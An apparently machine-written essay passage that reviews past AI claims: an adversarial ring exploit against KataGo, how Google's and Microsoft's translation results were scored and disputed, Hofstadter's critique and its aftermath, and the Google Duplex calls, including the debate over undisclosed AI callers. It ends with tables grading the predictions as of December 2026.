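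In its best trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once. A moderately good human player would see the danger many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading programs.

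KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 members of the same research group tested that defence along with two others, which were repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already been exposed to, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Nobody has tried this on AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released it, so it is unknown whether Lee could have won that way.

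The weakness is the period's clearest example of a system performing well without the competence its performance suggested. A person who could beat every professional would know when a large group was about to die. KataGo's thousands of wins against normal opponents did not guarantee that it would know, because normal opponents do not build rings. Michael Nielsen's warning about doctored pictures also applied to Go. But the failure is weak evidence about how useful the method is, since KataGo remains an excellent teacher for human players, who rarely meet an opponent trained to exploit it.

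| Claim | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu, in *Cracking Go*, 2007: engineers can build a champion-level Go machine within ten years by brute-force search | Not yet due | Right in direction, wrong in method |
| Coulom, in Levinovitz, 2014: a machine will win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | Right in direction, wrong in date | Right in direction, wrong in date |
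| David Levy, in HuffPost UK, from the 1990s on: programs will reach world-champion level in about 2035 | Not yet due | Right in direction, wrong in date |
| Lee Sedol, February 2016: he will win 5–0 or 4–1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Silver and Hassabis, 2016: AlphaGo's methods will one day help with climate modelling and disease | Not yet due | Right in direction, wrong in method |
| Hassabis, February 2016: the program will soon make smartphones more helpful | Wrong | Right in direction, wrong in date and method |
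| Rossi, in Conn, 2016: the techniques will work outside Go and other games | Not yet due | Right |
| Michael Nielsen, 2016: neural networks will greatly expand what computers can attack | Right | Right |
| Etzioni, in Vanian, 2016: AlphaGo's kind of AI will be difficult to apply elsewhere | Right | Wrong |
| Kambhampati, in ASU Now, 2017: AlphaGo Zero is narrow, and few real tasks have a perfect simulator | Right | Right |
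| *Wired*, in Langford, 2016: machines have conquered the last games | Wrong | Wrong |
| Slashdot, in Langford, 2016: "true AI" needs no big new breakthroughs | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |

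## Google's neural translation and Hofstadter's objection (2016–2018)

Judgments of a translation's quality can depend on who judges it and how much of the text they see. In September 2016, Google described a new translation system based on neural networks and reported that it came close to human translators on some tests. In January 2018, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried the system on passages from his own reading and concluded that it understood nothing. Two months later, Microsoft claimed human parity for translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters in its test could not tell that the machine's output was worse than a person's.

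### From phrase tables to neural networks

Google Translate had previously relied on a phrase table, a huge list of words and short phrases in one language with their possible translations in another. Software compiled the list from documents in both languages and gave each translation a probability. To translate a sentence, the program divided it into phrases, looked each one up, and searched for the combination and order of translations that scored best. Because it handled short stretches of text mostly separately, it often made mistakes when the right word depended on a word far away in the sentence.

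Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the replacement. It first breaks rare words into pieces, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and can therefore handle words that it has never seen whole. A network called the encoder turns each piece into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. A second network, the decoder, then writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, based on the source sentence and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

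P(translation | source) = P(y₁ | source) × P(y₂ | y₁, source) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, source)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the translation. The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes the source sentence as input.

A mechanism called attention controls which parts of the source sentence matter most at each step. It gives every source word a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

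weight of word t = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(s)

Suppose the program is translating "the red car" into French and is about to write "voiture" (car). If "the", "red" and "car" score 0, 1 and 3, their weights are about 4, 11 and 84 percent, so "car" supplies most of the information.

Earlier neural systems had been slow and bad with rare words, and they sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google used special chips to make its system faster and penalised translations that did not cover the whole source. It also had far more training text than academic groups, a hundred to a thousand times as much as the public collections for the same languages.

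### What "60 percent fewer errors" meant

Google asked people fluent in both languages to compare three translations of the same sentence, one from the old system, one from the new system and one by a human. They scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The test used 500 sentences for each language pair, drawn at random from Wikipedia and news sites.

| Direction | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Relative improvement |
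| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

Google summarised these results as a reduction in translation errors of about 60 percent. But nobody counted errors. The percentages match this formula:

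relative improvement = (neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

For Chinese to English, the new system closed (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694), or 60 percent, of the gap between the old system and the human translators. The shortfall from a perfect score of 6 fell by only 25 percent, from 2.306 to 1.737. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "60 percent fewer errors" will probably imagine something closer to the second calculation, which compares the systems with a perfect score.

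Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the test sentences were relatively simple and that raters did not always fully understand a sentence taken out of context. They left longer texts and especially difficult cases for later. Their numbers support their main claim, that the system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some test sets.

Google's researchers also found a reason to distrust automatic scoring. Translation researchers often use BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation's wording overlaps with a human translation. Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU score for English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters liked the translations no better, scoring them 4.44 with reinforcement learning and 4.46 without it. Google therefore left reinforcement learning out of the systems it tested in the six directions above.

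### Microsoft's claim of parity

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which systems translate the same texts. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested a Microsoft system on the Chinese news from the 2017 contest. Microsoft had trained Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese networks together, rewarding an English translation if the second network could recover the Chinese from it. Some of the networks also revised their first drafts. The final system chose among translations suggested by several networks.

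Bilingual workers hired online for small tasks saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. Its best system averaged 69.0, a new human translation 68.5, and Google's online service 54.1.

Microsoft defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. This is weaker than showing that they are equally good, since a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The headline scores came from three rounds of rating on a single sample of sentences. Microsoft also ran one round on each of three other samples. In all three, the human translation averaged higher than the best Microsoft system in each, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, though none of these differences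 was statistically significant.

Hassan and colleagues described the translation quality as "at human parity when compared to professional human translations", though they wrote that parity did not mean error-free translation and that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

### Whole articles and professional translators

Microsoft released its data, and within months two groups of researchers had used it to test the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters had missed errors because they saw only isolated sentences. They hired professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and the human one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

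For single sentences, the professionals showed no clear preference. Leaving out ties, they judged that the human translation expressed the meaning better in 86 of 189 cases, or 46 percent. For whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 cases, or 58 percent, a statistically significant difference. Other translators, who saw only the English, judged the human version better written in 62 percent of untied sentences and 69 percent of untied articles.

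In one article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system variously called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency. The system could not avoid it, because it translated each sentence separately.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. Only half of the 2,001 test sentences came from Chinese news. The rest came from English articles that WMT's organisers had paid people to translate into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the original Chinese in the test had a vocabulary about 13 percent more varied, by a standard measure, than the Chinese translated from English.

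Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the translations, with the neighbouring sentences visible. Toral's team converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Original language and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 |
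| Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Chinese, non-experts | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Raters clearly preferred the human translation when the text was originally Chinese. When it was originally English, the machine's small lead was not statistically significant. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than the non-experts did, and agreed with each other about twice as much, after allowing for chance. The study had only five raters, but Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found that its crowd workers had also significantly preferred the human translation of sentences first written in Chinese.

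The human translations were not very good, either. One began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had written it or had lightly corrected a machine's output. The machine therefore competed against weak human translations, and it still did worse than they did once the test used text originally written in Chinese.

Microsoft's finding holds for isolated sentences, where even the professionals in Läubli's study did not reliably prefer the human translations when judging meaning. Its wider claim of parity with professional translation was wrong. Still, the professionals preferred the machine's version of a whole article in 42 percent of untied cases, which would have been hard to imagine from the older systems built on phrase tables.

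### His car and her car

Hofstadter, best known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, once spent a year translating Pushkin's novel *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. He had read articles suggesting that human translators would soon do little more than correct machines' mistakes. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (The Atlantic, 2018), he admitted that the idea frightened him and that he hoped his tests would prove it wrong.

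Hofstadter's first test described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels" and a library each. In English, the choice between "his" and "her" depends on the owner, whereas the French "son" and "sa" agree with the grammatical gender of the thing owned. The French word for car is feminine, so "sa voiture" can mean either his car or her car. "Ses", which is used with plural nouns such as towels, can also mean either "his" or "her".

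Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes". Each phrase is a correct translation of its English counterpart, but the reader cannot tell that one car is his and the other hers. To keep the contrast, a translator has to understand the sentence's purpose and add words that are not in the English, as Hofstadter did with "sa voiture à elle" (her car) and "sa voiture à lui" (his car).

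He then had Google translate his French version back into English. That version made the owners' sexes explicit, but the program still wrote "his own car and his own car". This result is more damaging than the first because the program lost information that was in the text, whereas in the first test it had failed to add information that French leaves out.

Language Log's *"Human parity" in machine translation* shows a related failure in French fiction. A woman called Camille receives a message from her lover, and Google's English translation refers to "his intentions" and "his brain". Changing the name to Marie did not correct the pronouns.

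Hofstadter's German passage, about Austrian universities after the First World War, said that women scholars had no chance of a post. Google translated this as "scientists did not question anyway", which omitted the reference to women and lost the meaning. In a Chinese memoir, the program translated the name of the author's husband, Zhongshu, as "the book" and described him as a graduate student, although he was supervising graduate students. It also translated the title of an imperial assistant as "South study walking". Hofstadter did not know the title himself and had to search the web for its meaning.

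Hofstadter denied cherry-picking bad passages and said that the system blundered in nearly every paragraph he chose. But he did not count the errors, and his literary and historical texts were much harder than the simple sentences in Google's test. The system could come close to human translators on those sentences and still fail badly on the texts he chose.

### What he concluded from the mistakes

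The essay draws several larger claims from these failures, and they need to be judged separately. The claim about the system is that Google Translate processed strings of words without any idea of what they referred to, and so made mistakes that no competent translator would make. The examples support at least the claim about mistakes.

A friend had suggested that a million or a billion times more data might eventually solve the problem. Hofstadter disagreed. He thought more data would not bring a machine closer to understanding, because neural networks related words only to other words and not to ideas.

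Hofstadter also made a claim of principle, but it differed from Searle's about Watson. He called the view that computers cannot deal with meaning because they are made of the wrong material "facile nonsense". He saw no reason why machines could not one day translate jokes, novels and poems, but he thought they would first have to be as full of "ideas, emotions, and experiences" as people are, which he believed was "extremely far away". He gave no date, unlike the researchers surveyed in 2016, who estimated when machines would be able to do several translation tasks.

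### Flying without flapping

In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit (2018) agreed that Google Translate did not match good human translators, but objected to the idea that a machine had to work the way Hofstadter did. Hofstadter had described letting ideas "slosh back and forth" in his mind until he could express them in the other language. Shallit compared requiring this of a machine to insisting that an aeroplane must flap its wings, and argued that what mattered was whether the translation was good.

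Shallit also questioned how much experience a translator needs. He argued that a person who has never been to war can translate a passage about war, and a man can translate a novel by a woman. If machines could already produce mediocre translations without human experience, he saw no good reason why they could not eventually produce excellent ones. An anonymous reader replied that Hofstadter cared about the translator's intelligence, meaning its ability to make analogies and use concepts flexibly. Shallit thought this was too vague to test.

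In Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, the sinologist Victor Mair thought Hofstadter was asking too much. He argued that nobody sensible expected a program to match a skilled translator, and that it was still useful for getting the gist of a text in an unfamiliar language. When Mair ran the Chinese passage through Google again, the program got Zhongshu's name right twice, then translated it as "Zhong book". It still called him a graduate student, and it translated the imperial title as a "Southern study walk". Mair believed that he and Hofstadter had used different versions of the software, so the comparison does not measure progress.

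A doctoral student in language technology made a more technical objection in the comments. Hofstadter had said that the field did not try to represent anything beyond words and phrases, but many researchers were working on context and knowledge of the world. The student also pointed out that Hofstadter was guessing at the causes of individual errors. Hofstadter had written, for example, that the program translated the German word "Ungeraden" as "odd" because that was its usual translation in the data. The network could in theory use the context to choose another word, and nobody had investigated why it had not.

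Other readers defended "odd". The German author was a mathematician and had put the word in quotation marks, so it was probably a pun on odd numbers. Hofstadter's "undesirables" loses the pun. One reader noted that Hofstadter had translated a word meaning "most defenceless" as "most likely to be dismissed". These quibbles show that a single expert's translation is an imperfect standard, though they do not make Google's version a good one.

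### Translation after 2018

General-purpose language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. They can process a whole document at once, which removes the main cause of the errors Läubli and colleagues found. Current models easily handle Hofstadter's sentence about the couple with two cars, usually by adding "à lui" and "à elle". But that sentence is no longer a fair test, because Hofstadter published it with a correct translation and both have probably ended up in training data. A new sentence with the same difficulty would be better evidence.

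The WMT contests offer broader evidence. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of large language models had arrived but machine translation was "not solved yet".

By 2025, machine translation had become too good for the old tests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, chose harder texts, presented them as whole documents and used professional annotators. Critics had recommended the last two changes in 2018. According to Lara Translate's *Gemini vs GPT for translation in 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs in that contest's human evaluation. Lara Translate sells a competing service, so it had little reason to flatter Google. But a place in the top group does not by itself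 show that a system matched professional translators.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare all the systems directly. Google's 2016 system could not take instructions, but WMT also considered testing whether the 2026 systems could follow instructions about formality, keep to a glossary, and reproduce slang or a drawn-out "yuhuuuuuu".

One of the 2026 entries resembles Hofstadter's account of his own work, which ended with "revising, revising, and revising". In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write a series of translations, refining its earlier attempts. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best. In tests on the previous year's texts, this pairwise voting worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

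Progress has been much more uneven for languages with little written text. Hassan and colleagues had already observed that quality varied more or less directly with the amount of training data. Teach You Backwards' *Qualitative Analysis of Google Translate across 108 Languages* disputes press stories that Google had mastered universal translation, and argues that the service regularly fails at its basic task. For some languages, researchers are still assembling the necessary text. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents a translation system for an Amazonian language and a procedure for building the collection of texts it relies on.

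Errors are also most dangerous where users cannot see them. Philipp Angermeyer, a commenter on Language Log, pointed out in 2018 that people use Google Translate to write in languages they don't know. If a public office does this to save money on translators, it may not realize that its notices are gibberish, and the people who need them are excluded. Better systems produce gibberish less often in major languages, but fluent mistranslations are harder to spot.

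### Did translation need understanding?

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind in 2023. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said he had always believed that machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but had thought the goal too distant to worry about. He named translation among the abilities that had improved faster than he expected, and described the collapse of his beliefs as traumatic. He still complained, in an article that July, that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him. In another article, he urged people to keep learning foreign languages even though machines could translate for them.

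Hofstadter changed his mind about how soon machines would become capable, but that does not settle whether good translation requires understanding. The later success could mean that translation never needed understanding, and that enough text and computing power could replace it. It could also mean that good translation does need understanding and that the newer systems have acquired some.

Hofstadter gave a useful test of understanding when he discussed Google's mistranslation "There were few of them". He wrote that a baffled person would ask "Few of what?", but Google Translate could not begin to answer. Current language models can answer such questions about a passage, explain why a sentence contrasts two owners, and revise a translation when someone points out a lost meaning. If understanding means being able to do these things, the models have some of it, and Hofstadter may well have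 been right that translation depends on it.

If understanding requires emotions and human experiences, the evidence goes against Hofstadter's claim that good translation requires understanding. Most people do not think that language models have emotions or human experiences, yet the models translate ordinary text well between major languages. One could still argue that a great translation of a poem requires them, but this is harder to test because readers disagree about which translations are great.

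Hofstadter's prediction about data was less accurate. Nobody had to program ideas into the newer systems by hand. The systems learned from much more text, and they also had larger networks and better training methods. Even so, his friend's guess was much closer than his own.

| Claim | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, for Google, 2016: the system approaches average bilingual translators on some test sets | Right | Right |
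| Hassan and colleagues, for Microsoft, 2018: the system is at parity with professional translation of Chinese news | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hofstadter, 2018: Google Translate makes mistakes that no competent translator would make | Right | Right |
| Hofstadter, 2018: even much bigger databases will not solve machine translation's problems | Right | Wrong |
| Hofstadter, 2018: good translation needs understanding | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |
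| Hofstadter, 2018: machines will translate admirably only when they have emotions and experiences like ours | Not yet due | Wrong for ordinary text |
| Hofstadter, 2018: such machines are extremely far away | Right | Wrong about good translation |
| Shallit, 2018: machines can eventually translate excellently without human experience | Not yet due | Right for ordinary text |
| Mair, in Language Log, 2018: machine translation is useful for getting the gist | Right | Right |

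## Google Duplex telephones a hair salon (2018)

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recordings of Duplex, a system that made telephone calls in a human-sounding voice, at the company's annual developer conference. Google offered a few such recordings as evidence of what Duplex could do, whereas it had backed its earlier claims about translation with scores for hundreds of sentences.

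In the first call, Duplex rang a hair salon for a user who had asked for a haircut on Tuesday between ten and noon. When the employee asked for a moment to check, Duplex answered "mm-hmm". The South China Morning Post reported a wave of laughter from the audience of 7,000. Duplex asked for noon and, after some back and forth, settled for ten o'clock. In the second call, a male voice asked a restaurant for a table for four. Digital Trends reported that Google built the system because about 60 percent of American businesses had no online booking.

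### What Google's engineers described

Leviathan and Matias (2018) published a technical account, *Google Duplex*, the same day. They wrote that Duplex could talk naturally only in "closed domains", subjects narrow enough to explore thoroughly, and that it "cannot carry out general conversations". Google planned to test Duplex on restaurant bookings, haircut appointments and questions about holiday opening hours.

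Speech-recognition software turned the other person's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which reads its input step by step and carries information forward, then interpreted the text. It also used the sound of the call, the earlier conversation and the details of the request, because a phrase like "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock. Other software spoke the reply. Google trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each task.

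The "ums" that impressed the audience covered joins between pieces of recorded and synthetic speech and filled the time while the system was processing. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so in such cases Duplex could skip its main network and give a rougher, more hesitant reply in under a tenth of a second.

Leviathan and Matias also wrote that Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" without help. If it recognised that a task was too complex, it passed the call to a human operator. Operators also supervised its calls while it learned a new task. Pichai did not mention the operators in his presentation, but readers of the post knew about them.

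### Astonishment and the Turing test

BuzzFeed News' *Google's New AI Feature Sounds Like A Real Human* (2018) called Duplex "jaw-dropping" and possibly the creepiest feature ever shown at a technology conference. *Wired*, as quoted in The Week's *Google Duplex*, saw it as the next big step in natural conversation between people and machines. Peng's *Alphabet Chairman* (2018) reported that John Hennessy, a Turing Award winner and chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Duplex passed the Turing test "in the domain of making appointments", though not in general. The columnist David Gewirtz, in a column copied in MacSurfer's *Google Duplex beat the Turing test*, declared without that qualification that Duplex passed in speech as well as text. Business Standard's editorial *The killer app* (2018) said it appeared to pass.

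The Duplex calls were not a Turing test, because nobody on them was trying to detect a machine. The salon employee was trying to book an appointment and had no reason to be suspicious. The calls were good evidence that Duplex sounded human for about a minute, but very little evidence of how it would respond to questioning.

### Were the recordings edited?

The World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) noted that Google had not shown Duplex live. Nine days after the conference, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) raised more specific doubts. Neither business in the recordings gave its name when it answered, but all of the more than two dozen salons and restaurants that Axios called did. The recordings had no audible hair dryers or clattering plates, and neither business asked for a phone number. Google refused to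 identify the businesses, even when Axios offered a written promise to keep their names secret, and would not say whether it had edited the calls.

Mashable identified a restaurant from a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating there. Its manager said Google had given no warning of the call, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). This suggests Google had not arranged everything beforehand, but it is weak evidence about the calls played on stage, because Google's post presents the booking for that meal as a separate recording from the earlier restaurant call. PhoneArena later added "calls edited" to the headline of *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* Cutting out a salon's name to spare it unwanted attention would be harmless and would explain the most suspicious detail, though Google could have disclosed any such edit on stage.

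Journalists spoke to Duplex that June, and Ubergizmo found that it worked just as demonstrated. Another reporter confused it by asking about allergies and high chairs, and a human operator took over and finished the booking without her noticing. Gruber (2018), a technology blogger, quoted her surprise on learning this. He concluded that Google's breakthrough was in how human Duplex sounded, not how smart it was. Google's executives did not claim much more. Fortune (2018) reported that they described Duplex as an app for a few specific tasks, and that deciding what to say was still the complicated part.

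### The argument from three errands

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had both promoted alternatives to the Turing test, assumed that the recordings were genuine and criticised what Duplex could do. Gulf News syndicated their *New York Times* essay as *Artificial intelligence not even close to humanlike thought*. Google had the most AI researchers, enormous computing power and a huge amount of data, yet it was offering help with three errands. Marcus and Davis thought Duplex was narrow because the field "doesn't yet have a clue how to do any better", not because it was a small first step towards something larger.

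They argued that people can make infinitely many sentences from a modest set of words and rules, so no collection of recorded conversations can cover them all. Even a call to book a restaurant can take an unexpected turn, for instance if the restaurant is being redecorated that week. They wanted researchers to return to knowledge engineering, the older project of writing down human knowledge as rules that a computer can apply. They wrote that open-ended conversation was "nowhere in sight".

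Marcus and Davis were right about Duplex, as the high chairs showed, but their argument about the method was weaker. A neural network can handle sentences it has not seen before, and Google's translation system was already doing so every day. Google's failure to build a general conversationalist was fair evidence that nobody knew how to in 2018, but it was little guide to how long that would last. By 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could converse, though unreliably, on almost any subject, and ChatGPT reached the public four and a half years after the essay. Both came from training larger networks on more text, the strategy that Marcus and Davis wanted the field to reconsider.

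### How many calls people made

A year after the demonstration, New York Times reporters tried Duplex more than a dozen times for *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) and obtained four bookings, three of them made by human callers. One caller, a man with an Irish accent, laughed and said he was not a robot, and the waiter who took the call later praised the technology as "perfectly human". Google then confirmed that the caller worked in a call centre.

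The fourth call was fully automated and went well. The restaurant's manager kept asking for the date and the number of guests, and Duplex repeated them. When he asked whether there would be children, it said it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

Google told the newspaper that a person started about 25 percent of calls, and that a person stepped in during about 15 percent of the rest. The share of calls with no human caller is therefore

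(1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.64

By these figures, people took part in about 36 percent of calls. That fits the engineers' claim about a majority of tasks and contradicts the newspaper's statement that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans". The newspaper's four bookings are too few to disprove Google's figures. If people start a quarter of all calls, chosen at random, they will start at least three out of four about 5 percent of the time. The four calls were also not a random sample, because two went to the same restaurant, and Google said it may have lacked evidence that this restaurant took bookings. Android Authority (2019) listed other reasons for using a person, such as a customer's name that looked like a prank or a restaurant inside a hotel.

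In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported that 99 percent of calls were "entirely automated", a much higher share than before. Duplex had by then completed more than a million bookings and made over three million updates to business listings. Many of its calls now only checked opening hours, which is easier than booking a table, and Google gave no separate figure for bookings. If bookings were one call in twenty and all the other calls were fully automated, people could still have been assisting with a fifth of the bookings. The 99 percent figure also counted automated calls whether or not they succeeded.

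### Slow spread, and a retreat from the web

Duplex reached users gradually. Fortune (2019) reported that it was available in 43 American states in March 2019, at first only on Google's Pixel phones, while the company worked through local laws in the other seven. In October 2019 Google began a pilot in New Zealand that used Duplex to check shops' holiday hours. In October 2020, 29 months after the salon call on stage, Search Engine Roundtable reported that haircut bookings were live for some users.

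Google also used the name for Duplex on the Web, which filled in website forms to buy cinema tickets or rent a car. Search Engine Land's *Google shut down Duplex on the Web* reported that the service closed in December 2022. Google said it would concentrate on the voice technology, according to PhoneArena's *Google's Duplex on the Web is going to the graveyard*. Neowin, citing TechCrunch, gave as a likely reason that the service had to crawl websites for hours a day and relied on models tuned to the layouts of particular sites. This was the same closed-domain approach Google had used for phone calls, but websites vary far more than restaurant bookings do.

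### Telephone agents in 2025 and 2026

Google introduced a new round of automated calls in July 2025, at first to ask businesses such as dry cleaners and pet groomers about prices. By November its software was also calling shops to ask what they had in stock and sending customers a summary (Google, 2025). In September 2026 owners of the Pixel 11 phone could have Google's Gemini assistant place orders, make appointments and wait on hold. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported that users could read a live transcript and take over at any time.

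In November, Google widened access again by making Tasks, the part of Gemini that runs errands, free in six countries, with the newest features starting in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). These features include calling businesses and making purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). Meta's assistant Muse also makes reservations and waits on hold, but only for paying users (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*).

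There is little public evidence of how often these calls succeed. The available measurements mostly concern parts of the job, such as knowing when to stop talking. AI Rudder, which makes one calling service, says its model ties for the fewest false alarms on a test of detecting interruptions. In LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), a reprinted press release, the company's chief executive said that a single "mm-hmm" can still make an AI agent fail a call, because the agent mistakes it for a question and stops mid-sentence. AI Rudder sells a remedy, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. In 2018, the audience laughed when Duplex itself said "mm-hmm" during a call.

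Google's post *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* presents the new calls as a continuation of the old ones. The product is continuous in that Google still uses the Duplex name and still lets businesses opt out, and the five states its help page excludes from automated bookings were all excluded in March 2019. But the method has changed. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*, reports that Google once trained a separate dialogue model for each kind of call and now runs the whole system on its Gemini 4 models. Users can now describe an errand in ordinary words instead of choosing from a list. Duplex gave Google years of practice at calling real businesses, and general language models widened the range of errands. The 2016 survey of AI researchers had included a similar job, telephone banking, among its milestones.

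### Should a machine say that it is one?

The loudest complaint in May 2018 was that the people who answered the phone had not known they were talking to a machine. Critics quoted by Scientific American called this deceptive and "so obviously wrong". Google's post had promised transparency, but only in general terms. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, described the company's fuller response as belated. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* says the backlash led Google to have the caller identify itself, and the automated call that the *New York Times* witnessed in 2019 began with that disclosure.

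Gewirtz expected laws requiring automated callers that sound human to identify themselves. California passed a law in September 2018 against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes, but it covers online communication, not telephone calls. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much closer to what Gewirtz expected. It requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and it set August 2026 as the starting date. Lawmakers took up the problem the critics had identified, although this does not show that Duplex caused the legislation.

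Disclosure has a drawback that got less attention in 2018. Some businesses hung up in 2026 when they realised that Muse was an AI. Meta tried having human contractors make the calls instead, but gave up after privacy concerns and trouble with some of the call-centre workers. The critics had worried about machines passing as people, but customers of Duplex and Muse also had reason to ask whether a person was listening in on an errand they thought they had given to a machine.

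| Claim made in 2018 | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hennessy, in Peng: Duplex passes the Turing test for making appointments | Wrong | Wrong |
| Leviathan and Matias: Duplex completes most of its tasks without human help | Right | Right |
| Axios: Google has not provided basic evidence for its demonstration | Right | Right |
| Marcus and Davis, in Gulf News: Duplex can handle only a few kinds of errand | Right | Right |
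| Marcus and Davis: open-ended conversation is nowhere in sight | Wrong | Wrong |
| Marcus and Davis: AI needs to return to knowledge written as rules | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gewirtz, in MacSurfer: laws will make human-like calls identify themselves | Not yet due | Right for the European Union |

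## GPT-2 and machine-written stories (2016–2019)

Readers of a machine-written story cannot tell from the finished text how much of it people wrote, chose or rearranged, just as outsiders could not tell how often a person was speaking in Duplex's calls to restaurants. Three machine-written works of fiction drew wide press coverage in 2016 and 2017. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote much more fluently than the programs used for those works.

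### What people contributed to three early works

The Hoshi Shinichi Award is a Japanese prize for short fiction that accepts entries from non-humans. In March 2016 newspapers reported that a computer's story had passed the first round, and Smithsonian made a stronger claim in its headline, *An AI-Written Novella Almost Won a Literary Prize*. The story, "The Day a Computer Writes a Novel", was about 100 sentences long, too short to be a novella.

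Sato (2016), one of its makers, gave a more modest account in *A Challenge to the Third Hoshi Shinichi Award*. The team wrote a sample story, divided it into parts, and wrote alternative wordings for each part. The program then made choices that had to fit together. For example, if it picked hot weather from a list of five kinds, it could add a sentence about the air conditioner. The team had fixed the plot in advance, and preparation took about a month per story. The team had therefore written almost all the wording, much as Narrative Science's staff did for baseball reports, but it submitted the program's output unchanged.

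The organisers said that 11 of the 2,561 entries had involved computer programs. Four of these were public, and one of the four had passed the first of four rounds, but the organisers did not say which. Two of the four came from another team, which had AI programs play the party game Werewolf and a person write up the result as a story. The entry that passed may therefore have contained no machine-written sentences. Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016) reported that a prize-winning novelist was surprised by how well written all four were, but thought they needed better characters and fuller scenes.

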